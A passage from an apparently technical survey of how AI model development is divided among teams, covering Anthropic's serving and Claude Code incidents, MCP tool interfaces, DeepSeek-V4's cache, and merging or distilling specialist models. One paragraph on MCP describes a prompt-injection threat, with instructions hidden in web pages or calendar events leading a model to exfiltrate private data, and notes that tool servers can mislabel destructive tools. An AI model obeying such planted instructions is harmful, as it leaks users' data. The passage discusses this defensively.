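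The first involved request routing. From August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, a separate component that spreads requests over servers, made the existing fault much worse by sending more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to go back there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message.

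The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so some users who asked a question in English got a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic deployed the faulty configuration on August 25 and reversed it on September 2.

A correct repair exposed the third fault. When Claude generates text, the serving software calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likelier ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when running on TPUs. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same top token could identify different ones.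 Engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after that one, and even on whether debugging tools were on. This resembles the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues warn about, in which a fix depends on somebody else's error. Anthropic had to work with the compiler's developers on the bug, and meanwhile switched to an exact operation, which had become fast enough to use.

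Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. The evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an occasional wrong token barely affects a score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like ordinary variation, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed the first fix, and the repair took another two weeks to reach every platform.

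Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that users reach. The second change matters more for component ownership because a test of the weights before release can't detect a router that later sends requests to the wrong place.

### The system prompt and the harness

The interface between harness and model is formally simple, but a model may have been trained on a particular harness. Hugging Face's June 2026 post attributes part of the improvement in coding tools to this kind of training and describes most leading labs' models and harnesses as fitting "like hand in glove". A developer can connect another harness, but the model may perform less well with it.

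In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model. One was the system prompt line about shorter answers, described earlier. The other two affected how long the model reasoned and how much of its earlier reasoning it could still access.

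On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the people making the decision considered the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and although Anthropic made the setting easier to find, most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

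The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit are available on later turns. It also keeps a temporary copy of the processed prompt, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache would be gone after an hour without activity anyway, so engineers decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after such a break. But from March 26, a bug cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost the record of its reasons, it became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated clearing also made the cache useless, which probably explains why some users ran out of their allowance sooner than expected.

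This bug got through human and automated code review, tests of individual functions and of the complete program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

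The fault involved the harness, the programming interface to the model, and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories. Finding this fault required reading code from more than one component, but one example can't establish how much the wider access helps.

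The prompt line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wrote it partly because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received it too. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. The 3% drop appeared only in a wider set of evaluations run during the investigation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every prompt change, and to give model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.

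The three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline in the model. The boundary still helped Anthropic quickly rule out the inference system, and it let engineers reverse each change separately, which OpenAI could not do with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Tools and safety classifiers

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). The harness requests a list of tools from a tool server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. A weather tool, for instance, might require a location. The model chooses a tool, the harness sends the call, and the server returns a result.

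Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server specify the structure of its results, and requires the results to match. A weather service can replace its database or rewrite all its code without telling anyone, provided the tool's name, arguments and results stay the same. This is close to what Parnas recommended. But the model may read the tool's description when choosing a tool, so rewording the description can change how often the model uses the tool, even if the code stays the same.

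The protocol can check the form of a result, but not whether a server is trustworthy. If a server labels a tool as read-only, a harness might skip asking the user for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns in a March post that an untrusted server could label a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. Harnesses must treat labels from such servers as unreliable hints. Tool names are a smaller problem. They need to be unique only within one server, so a harness may have to distinguish between two tools called "search" from different servers.

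Some risks come from combinations of tools. The same post uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or calendar event, so an attacker could get a model with all three to read private data and send it away. An email search tool may be harmless until the user adds a tool that can post to the internet. The owners of the two tools may not know about each other, so only the harness can detect the combination.

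The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is widely used, but its core design is still changing. The project announced a new version on July 28, when its main software kits were being downloaded almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The new version removed sessions, in which a server kept track of earlier requests on the same connection. Every request now includes the information needed to interpret it, so any copy of a server can answer it.

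A tool that needs memory must now return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. This makes servers easier to run, but the model now has to keep track of what the connection used to track, and if it loses the number, it can no longer use the basket. Developers whose software relied on sessions have to rewrite it. The project also now requires deprecated features to keep working for at least twelve months. Most of the other boundaries described here have no comparable rule. Claude Code users, for example, had no notice period before a line of its system prompt changed.

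A separate safety classifier has a simpler interface than a tool, and its owner can retrain or replace it without changing the model's weights. But the classifier's accuracy depends on other components. If a new model writes in a different style, or a harness starts including long tool results in its requests, the classifier may make more mistakes even though nobody has changed it. Its owner needs to know about those changes and test the classifier on the new text.

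### A boundary given up for speed

The DeepSeek-V4 family of models shows why a developer might deliberately remove a boundary. When a language model predicts a token, its attention layers look up numbers, called keys and values, for the tokens before it. The inference engine stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. PagedAttention, a common method of managing the cache, divides it into fixed-size blocks, much as an operating system divides memory into pages. The engine's developers can then manage memory for many models without knowing much about each one, as long as all the layers store their entries in a similar way.

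DeepSeek-V4's layers don't all use the same cache format. To handle contexts of up to 1 million tokens, some layers compress every 4 tokens into one cache entry and others compress every 128. The model also keeps uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, and it has to store tokens until there are enough to compress together. These parts of the cache have different sizes and different rules for deleting old entries. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this breaks the basic assumptions behind PagedAttention.

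DeepSeek's engineers put the recent and waiting tokens in a separate pool of fixed size. Each block of compressed entries had to cover a number of tokens divisible by both 4 and 128. The smallest such block covers 128 tokens, which gives 32 entries in one kind of layer and only 1 in the other. But attention kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention on the chip, usually rely on every block having the same number of entries to run fast. The engineers therefore designed the cache layout and the kernel together, for example by padding blocks to line up with the chip's memory.

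Parnas would have wanted one module to hide that layout, but here a decision about the model's architecture affects the serving software. If an architect changed the first compression ratio from 4 to 6, the smallest shared block would cover 384 tokens, with 64 entries in one kind of layer and 3 in the other. The people responsible for the cache and the kernel would have to check that both still worked efficiently.

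In return, DeepSeek's larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed with a context of 1 million tokens. Most of that saving probably comes from the compression rather than the shared layout, but the compression required a cache that the standard method couldn't manage. The saving matters most for very long contexts, so a developer whose users send short prompts would have less reason to give up a replaceable engine.

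DeepSeek also let a decision about serving affect training. The finished model stores some of its weights as 4-bit numbers to save memory, and post-training simulates that low precision so that the model can adapt to it. If the serving team later wanted a different format, the post-training team might have to do more work.

In one respect, though, designing training and inference together produced a stricter interface. During reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates the answers and separate training software calculates the gradients. If they round numbers differently, the training software calculates slightly different probabilities for the tokens than the engine did when generating them. DeepSeek wrote kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference, regardless of the other requests in the same batch. A developer using somebody else's inference engine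 would have to either accept the difference or persuade the engine's maintainers to adopt the same kernels.

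## How can teams train specialists separately and combine them into one model?

Several developers now divide post-training by domain. They train several copies of one checkpoint, each for a single domain, such as code or safety, with its own data and methods. Each resulting specialist is a complete model. The developer then combines the specialists into one model for release.

Training specialists separately avoids two problems with shared training. Teams that take turns training one model can damage each other's work, and teams that train together have to agree on a mixture of data. While the specialists are separate, each can have a clear owner. The code team can change its learning rate or drop a dataset without affecting the maths team. Once the developer combines the specialists, the same weights hold some of every team's work, and nobody can separate out the code team's contribution.

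### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to combine specialists is to average their weights:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Kθ_K, where α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K = 1

Here θ₁ is the list of all the weights in the first specialist, and α₁ is the share it gets. If every specialist started from the same checkpoint θ₀, write Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ for everything that the first specialist's training changed. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula is equivalent to

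θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_KΔ_K

so each specialist's changes enter the merged model at a fraction of their original size. Task arithmetic drops the requirement that the shares add up to 1. In its plainest form it adds every specialist's changes in full.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the common checkpoint is (1.0, 2.0). Code training moves it to (1.4, 2.0), and maths training moves it to (1.2, 1.6). An equal average gives (1.3, 1.8), which keeps only half of the maths change to the second weight. Task arithmetic adds both changes to the checkpoint and gives (1.6, 1.6), which keeps that change in full but moves the first weight further than either specialist did. Neither calculation accounts for what the weights do, so the developer has to test the merged model.

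### How Cohere built Command A

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, used weighted averages twice in making Command A, a model with 111 billion weights. Cohere (2025), in *Command A*, calls it the first large-scale attempt to combine several parallel tracks of specialists. The work went in six steps:

1. Cohere fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions.
2. From that model it trained six specialists by supervised fine-tuning: code, maths, safety, multilingual, general long-context, and retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from documents that a search has found.
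3. It merged the six.
4. From the merged model it trained six new specialists for the same domains, this time with reinforcement learning or with pairs of better and worse answers.
5. It merged those six.
6. It "polished" the result with further training aimed at what people prefer.

Training the specialists separately let each domain use the method that suited it. Software can check answers in maths and code, so those specialists could learn from automatic rewards, while safety and multilingual training used preference pairs. The safety specialist combined two methods in one stage, using fine-tuning examples to make it safer and preference pairs to keep it helpful. The amounts of data also differed, because developers can generate code problems in bulk but depend more on human annotators for safety. *Command A* presents the main attraction of merging as letting each team work at its own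 pace and choose the amount of data and the settings that worked best for its domain.

All six specialists started from the same instruction-following model, for two reasons. Some domains use special tokens, such as those that mark a tool call, and a specialist trained without those tokens doesn't learn weights for them. Cohere tried merging those weights only from the specialists that had trained them, but starting every specialist from a model already trained on the tokens worked much better. Post-training also tended to weaken the model's handling of long documents, and that ability was easier to preserve if every specialist started with it.

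Cohere then chose the shares by hand. If a merged candidate was weak in one domain, its engineers raised that specialist's share, and they also tried many small changes around the current best candidate. A larger share usually improved the specialist's own domain. But the shares have to add up to 1, so other specialists lost some of theirs, and the resulting damage was much harder to predict. More complicated merging methods, including task arithmetic, didn't significantly improve the results.

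Cohere looked for specialists that harmed each other by merging all but one and comparing the result with the full merge. If the code score rises when the multilingual specialist is left out, for example, the two conflict. Some conflicts came from small differences in the style or formatting of data the specialists shared. Cohere kept the specialists compatible by adding a little data from other domains to each one's training. It concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was alone.

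That conclusion limits how independent the teams can be. A specialist's owner has to include other domains' data, follow a shared format, and sometimes accept a weaker specialist for the sake of the merge. *Command A* adds that a significant part of the merging effort went into changing how the specialists were trained. The code team could therefore finish its specialist, find that it conflicts with another, and have to retrain it. This still takes less coordination than a single shared run, but it doesn't meet the first test of a real division, which is that one owner can change a part without making work for anyone else.

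The merge takes little computation. Testing takes much more, because the team has to run each candidate on every benchmark, and Cohere calls evaluation a significant bottleneck. About 500 separate metrics informed the final model. Cohere believes using that many would have been far less practical in a more centralised organisation, though it had no centrally trained version of Command A to compare with.

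### How much of the specialists survived

The merged model kept most of the specialists' ability on the benchmarks Cohere tracked. Its scores were 1.8% lower on average than the specialists', and the vast majority were within 2.5% of the best specialist's. It lost the least in retrieval and general ability and the most in code. Large changes to the shares usually moved a domain's score by only 2–3%, so the exact shares didn't matter much at this size. A few more steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate raised many scores to the specialists' level or above. Cohere's intuitive explanation is that averaging leaves the different abilities slightly misaligned inside the network and a little training realigns them.

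People rated the merged model less favorably than its benchmark scores suggest. Cohere asked annotators to compare its models' answers with GPT-4o's in a blind test, where a score of 50% means a tie.

| Type of prompt | Merged model before polishing | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Merging may not have caused the low starting scores, since *Command A* does not report that comparison for the specialists. But keeping 98% of the benchmark scores was clearly not enough to produce a model that people liked.

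Polishing closed much of the gap. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model ranked them, and Cohere fine-tuned the model on the best one. Cohere then alternated between training on stored pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on fresh ones, so that one phase could correct a decline caused by the other. Polishing changes weights for every domain at once, and Cohere found that it did more than anything else to make the model respond both safely and helpfully. So whoever ran the polishing had more influence over the finished model's safety than whoever trained the safety specialist.

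Training specialists separately also makes it easier to remove someone's contribution, but only until new specialists are trained from the merged model. Suppose Cohere had learned, just after the first merge, that the code specialist had trained on data Cohere had no right to use. It could have averaged the other five specialists in new proportions. But all six second-round specialists started from the merged model, so each inherited part of the first code specialist. Removing it after that would have meant repeating the second round, the second merge and the polishing. Even then, the model would still be influenced by any of the disputed data that other specialists had used to stay compatible.

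### Merging with the help of the specialists' own answers

Task arithmetic applies the code specialist's changes even when the merged model is working on maths. When a maths problem produces the input x to a layer, the code specialist's changes to that layer, Δ_code, add an unwanted Δ_code·x to its output. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a model merged this way from a maths and a code specialist scored lower than the maths specialist on AIME25, a set of competition problems.

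Their alternative chooses each layer's weights W so that the layer reproduces each specialist's output on that specialist's own inputs as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ_d w_d · E‖Wx − W_d x‖²

where W_d is specialist d's version of the layer, w_d is how much the developer cares about that specialist, and the average runs over the inputs the layer receives while specialist d reads its own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training.

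In the two-weight example, if maths text activates only the first input and code text only the second, the best choice is (1.2, 2.0), with the first weight from the maths specialist and the second from the code specialist. This exactly preserves each specialist's behaviour on its own kind of text. If maths and code produced statistically identical inputs, the method could not tell them apart, and its solution would be the ordinary weighted average.

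Yang and colleagues tested the method on two Olmo 3 specialists with 7 billion weights. Each answered 256 training problems, and the researchers kept 175 maths answers and 92 code answers. The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the maths specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. It scored slightly lower than each specialist in that specialist's own domain. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, for instance, it scored 84.1%, compared with the code specialist's 86.0%. On AIME25 it scored 38.3%, compared with the maths specialist's 43.3%, a difference of six answers in 120, but the gap closed when the researchers ran both models at the same numerical precision.

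The choice of answers mattered more than the mathematics of the merge. The maths specialist sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. These answers were few but so long that they made up a large share of the text, and when they were included, the method did no better on AIME25 than task arithmetic. A team that supplies a specialist for this kind of merge therefore also has to supply good samples of the specialist's answers, and inspecting the weights would not reveal bad samples. It is still unclear how well the method would work with a dozen specialists whose domains overlap more than maths and code do.

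### Distillation from several teachers

On-policy distillation combines specialists by training another model, the student, to imitate them. The student generates an answer to a prompt. The specialist for the prompt's domain, the teacher, then calculates the probability it would have given each possible next token at every position in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

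*DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_θ is the student, π_i is teacher i, and w_i is that teacher's weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At one position in the text it is the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of π_θ(v) · ln(π_θ(v)/π_i(v)). People call this the reverse divergence because it averages over the student's probabilities and not the teacher's.

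Suppose a student has just written "import" in a Python program and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(student/teacher) | Student × ln(student/teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numpy | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.34 | −0.17 |
| math | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| random | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to 0.16. The largest contribution comes from "random", to which the student assigns three times the teacher's probability, so training mainly makes "random" less likely and "numpy" more likely. The total reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

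If the student instead imitated answers that the teachers wrote, as in ordinary fine-tuning, it would only learn how to continue from a teacher's good start. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as the main reason to train on the student's text. However, the teacher then has to judge passages it would never have written, and its judgement may be unreliable.

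DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4, in domains including maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, each with its own length penalty, so that the finished model could offer all the settings. The previous version had a mixed reinforcement learning stage, which trained one model on several domains together. DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with distillation, which it says in practice avoids the performance losses that often come with merging weights or mixed training. This is DeepSeek's account of its own experience, and measuring those losses would require a controlled comparison.

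One form of distillation saves computing resources by comparing probabilities only for the token the student wrote. In the example, a single reading would be −0.34, 0 or 1.10. Over many readings these average to 0.16, but any one of them can be misleading. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of all the tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Storing that many probabilities for every position and every teacher would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the much smaller list of numbers from each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

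MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses the form that takes less compute. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the student receives a reward at each token based on how much more probable the token was under the teacher than under the student, plus a reward for the outcome of the whole answer. In the example, writing "numpy" would earn a reward of 0.34 and writing "random" would incur a penalty of 1.10. The outcome reward gives the student a way to outperform its teachers, because the student can earn it for a correct answer to which the teacher would have given a low probability.

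The South Korean company Upstage decided against an outcome reward for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion weights. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026), its developers trained twelve specialists:

- three for reasoning (maths, science and code)
- five for tools and longer tasks (coding, general tool use, search, and office work in one or several workspaces)
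- four for behaviour (instruction following, human preference, safety, and knowing when not to answer)

Without an outcome reward, the student had to write only one answer per prompt, instead of a group of answers to compare, and could not learn to exploit a faulty grader at this stage. The developers accepted that this made the student less likely to surpass its teachers, because they wanted it to match twelve specialists that were already strong. Their evaluation compares the student only with other companies' models and its own predecessor, so it doesn't show how closely the student matched the specialists.

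Upstage sends each prompt to exactly one teacher, so someone has to decide which. Given a hypothetical request to write a program that steals passwords, the coding teacher might help and the safety teacher might refuse. If the developer assigns the prompt to the coding teacher, the student gets no signal from the safety teacher on it. Any pipeline that assigns prompts this way has to settle such cases. The decision affects both specialists, but neither specialist's owner is responsible for it.

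### What each team has to hand over

With merging, the weights are the interface. Every specialist needs the same architecture as the merged model, so no team can add a layer by itself. Distillation is less restrictive because a teacher can be larger than its student or built differently, though the two must use the same vocabulary when training compares whole sets of probabilities. But the teachers have to stay available during training. Upstage could not fit twelve 250-billion-weight models on its accelerators at once, so it kept one there and swapped in the others as their prompts came up.

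Distillation also requires running every domain's environment a second time, so that the student can write its own answers. Yue and colleagues avoided this by training the student on logs from the specialists' own training. When a team trains a specialist by reinforcement learning, its software can record every prompt, answer, token probability and reward, though teams normally throw these logs away. The student learns from the logs in the order in which the specialists produced them. At step 50, it learns from the answers each specialist wrote at its own step 50, and also moves towards the token probabilities of the fully trained specialist.

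Replaying the logs in order keeps the answers similar to ones the student might have written itself, because the student starts from the same checkpoint as the specialists and follows the path they took. Shuffling the logs consistently made the results worse. The researchers tested this on a 4-billion-weight model with specialists in mathematical reasoning, search and database queries. They report that replay produced a better student than distillation from the same specialists, at about a third of the cost. A search team could therefore hand over a file and its finished specialist without ever letting another team use its search environment.

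| Method | What each specialist's team supplies | What the teams have to agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weights | Architecture, starting checkpoint, formatting of shared data |
| Least-squares merge | Weights and a few hundred good answers | Architecture and starting checkpoint |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher that can be run, prompts, and any environments | Vocabulary, and which teacher handles which prompts |
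| Replay of training logs | Complete logs and the final specialist | Starting checkpoint and a matching schedule of training steps |
| Joint reinforcement learning | Prompts, environments and rewards | The algorithm, the settings and the mixture of domains |

With the first four methods, a developer that has kept the separate specialists can replace or drop one and recombine the set. It then has to retest every domain, because changing one specialist can alter the others' results.

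### Comparison with joint reinforcement learning

Joint reinforcement learning trains one model on all the domains at once, so it doesn't produce separately owned specialists. Developers would have a good reason to accept the coordination it requires if it gave much better results, but available comparisons mostly favour specialists, by modest margins and with important exceptions.

Yue and colleagues report that their replay method substantially outperformed joint training with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. But the comparison was unequal. To keep costs down, the jointly trained models learned from 576 answers at each step, while the replay student learned from 1,536, for totals of about 173,000 and 461,000 over 300 steps. Producing the specialists' logs also took about seven times as much computation as training the student on them.

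Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained three maths specialists from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, each on a different dataset. One dataset, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems. They then distilled every pair of specialists, and all three together, into student models, and trained other copies of Qwen3-8B jointly on the same combinations of datasets.

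Both methods raised average scores on the two easier benchmarks but lowered them on harder competition problems. The original model averaged about 79% on the harder problems, while the distilled students scored 11.2 percentage points lower and the jointly trained models 15.7 points lower. The researchers had not tuned the mixtures for either method, so better settings might change the gap.

The difference may be because distillation changed the weights less. In the experiments with single specialists, a student's total change from Qwen3-8B was 55% as large as its teacher's, and the two scored about the same on the easier problems. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that smaller changes are less likely to damage abilities that aren't being trained, but they haven't tested whether this explains the smaller losses.

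Joint training outperformed distillation from separate specialists in an artificial test. The researchers taught a tiny network two arithmetic operations separately, then tested whether it could apply one after the other. Students distilled from one specialist for each operation improved quickly but stopped at 80–90% accuracy. Joint reinforcement learning, after a short round of fine-tuning, eventually overtook them, and runs with five random seeds supported the result. Joint training probably did better because it receives a signal for whether an answer is correct, while a distilled student learns only from its teachers' outputs, including their errors.

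### What the combined model loses

A student can nearly match its teachers on what they taught and still lose abilities that the original model had. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with one specialist at a time, students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks but fell 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B on the harder ones. A developer who compared each student only with its teacher, on the kind of problem the teacher specialized in, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

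The specialists had already lost 11.4 points on those harder problems, so the students could have inherited the loss. The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks also makes some loss likely. They counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so on every benchmark in the harder group, at least one specialist had lost at least 3% of that score.

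A second experiment addresses much of this objection. Its teacher was Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was generally better than Qwen3-8B on the hard problems too. The students still ended 3.0 points below the original Qwen3-8B on those problems. The teacher had the ability, but the narrow prompts gave the students too little chance to learn it. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with a broader set, the student beat the original model on all five benchmarks. The choice of prompts seems to matter as much as the choice of teacher, at least for a model of this size. A smaller preliminary test with a 235-billion-weight model showed no sign that the problem becomes minor as models grow.

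Tasks that need two specialists' skills at once are another weak point. Wang and colleagues distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student. The student improved on every benchmark for the separate skills, but on questions about code in very long documents it scored 44%, the same as the original model, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Joint reinforcement learning reached 46% but made the model slightly worse at long documents in general. All of these scores are multiples of two, which suggests the test had about 50 questions, so distillation and joint reinforcement learning may differ by a single answer.

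The other combinations gave mixed results. The student trained in code and tool use solved 8.1% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.6% for the original model, 7.8% for the jointly trained model and 9.8% for the teacher. The student trained in maths and long documents improved from 55.4 to 60.6 on one combined test but fell from 50.9 to 49.8 on another. Across all three combinations, distilled students scored about 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Jointly trained models scored about 26% below, even though their training had all the data in one place.

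This weakness matters more when different teams own the specialists. The code team can show that the final model kept its coding score, and the long-document team can do the same for its own score. Neither team has a reason to test questions about very long programs, even though a customer with a large codebase may ask mostly those. Someone who doesn't own a specialist has to own these combined tests, and probably some combined training data.

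The starting checkpoint's abilities need similar protection, because no specialist's score reflects all of them. Wang and colleagues tried using the original model, Qwen3-8B, as an extra teacher. While a student learned school maths from a specialist, they also trained it to match Qwen3-8B on coding prompts. Its score on the AIME25 competition problems rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, higher than the score of either the original model or the specialist, and its school-maths score fell by only 0.2 points. However, AIME25 was one of eight tests that went beyond the specialist's training data, and the extra prompts improved the student's score on only five of them.

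## Can separately trained parts stay separate in the finished model?

Averaging and distillation both end with one set of weights that holds some of every team's work. A developer could instead keep each team's weights separate in the finished model and choose among them for every token. The mixture-of-experts architecture, which many large models already use, allows this, but its usual training method doesn't produce parts that anyone could own.

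### Why ordinary experts have no natural owner

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which then processes each token by itself. A mixture of experts replaces the feedforward block with several parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores all the experts, converts the scores to probabilities and keeps the highest few. The layer's output is

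y = Σ_i g_i(x) E_i(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the probability the router gave it. The sum covers only the chosen experts, and skipping the others saves computation.

Developers usually train all the experts and the router together on all the data, and despite the name, nothing ties an expert to a subject such as medicine or law. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, measured how coherent the experts are in two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Allen Institute's OLMoE. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many recognisable features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in a single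 group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while random assignment would give about 16.6. The experts are somewhat coherent, but each covers many unrelated topics.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that unrelated topics rarely appear together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. The second is that developers usually penalise the router for using some experts much more than others. If a training batch contains only a few topics, this penalty pushes the router to spread each topic over many experts.

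Researchers disagree about what the experts do instead. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as specialists in narrow operations, such as joining the fragments of a word, with subject knowledge mostly in deeper layers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons specific to one domain, but inside experts that serve several domains. On either account, a lab couldn't identify a set of experts as the medical ones and assign them to its medical team.

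In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested this by removing experts. They trained an ordinary model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token, then kept only the experts that the router used most for one subject, such as physics or history. Scores on exam questions in that subject fell by about 10 points on average with 32 experts left, and by about 15 with 16 left. The router had assigned tokens to experts largely by features like prepositions and proper names, which occur in every subject.

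The paper's own model, also called EMO, has the same architecture as the ordinary one but a different training rule. The router first picks a pool of experts for each document, and each token's 8 experts must come from that pool. Since most documents stay on one subject, groups of experts form around subjects such as health or US politics. Keeping 32 experts then lowered scores by only about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered them by about 3. The complete model scored about as well as the ordinary one on most tests, though lower on school maths (12.0 against 13.9).

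EMO's groups are still not owned components. A hospital's records and a newspaper's health pages would probably train many of the same experts, so removing those experts would remove what the model learned from both. Ownership requires someone to decide in advance whose data trains which weights.

### From labelled domains to separate training

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) divided their training text by source into eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each domain one expert in every layer. During training, all the tokens in a document went to the expert for its domain. The domain experts helped small models most. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 20.6 to 18.4 for the smallest model, but for the largest it was 13.8 with or without domain experts. Mixing several experts' predictions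 reduced the largest model's perplexity to 13.4.

Developers can add a DEMix expert for a new domain or delete one they don't want. But all the domains train the same attention blocks, so deleting the legal expert leaves in place whatever those blocks learned from court opinions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore call the model "(partially) disentangled". Developers also have to train on the eight domains in one synchronised run.

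Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, keeps the domains completely separate. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training a copy of a starting model on each domain, independently of the others. When a prompt arrives, the software works out which domains it belongs to, runs the matching models and averages their predictions for the next token. An owner can withdraw by removing its model. But because there is no single model, nobody can fine-tune the combination to follow instructions or train it by reinforcement learning.

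Branch-Train-MiX combines the specialists back into one model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on maths, code and Wikipedia. The maths specialist's score rose from 14.7 to 39.5 on a test of school maths, but forgetting lowered its score on trivia questions from 58.5 to 37.1. The researchers then used the feedforward blocks of the three specialists and the original model as experts, averaged the attention blocks and added a new router. Because these pieces had never worked together, the researchers trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens from all four datasets.

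The result outperformed Branch-Train-Merge on every task, but the last step undoes most of the separation because it requires all the data in one place and lets maths text change the code expert. *MixtureKit* (2025) makes a similar criticism and describes another method, BTS, which keeps every specialist intact and trains only small connecting layers between them.

### FlexOlmo: a shared model as the anchor

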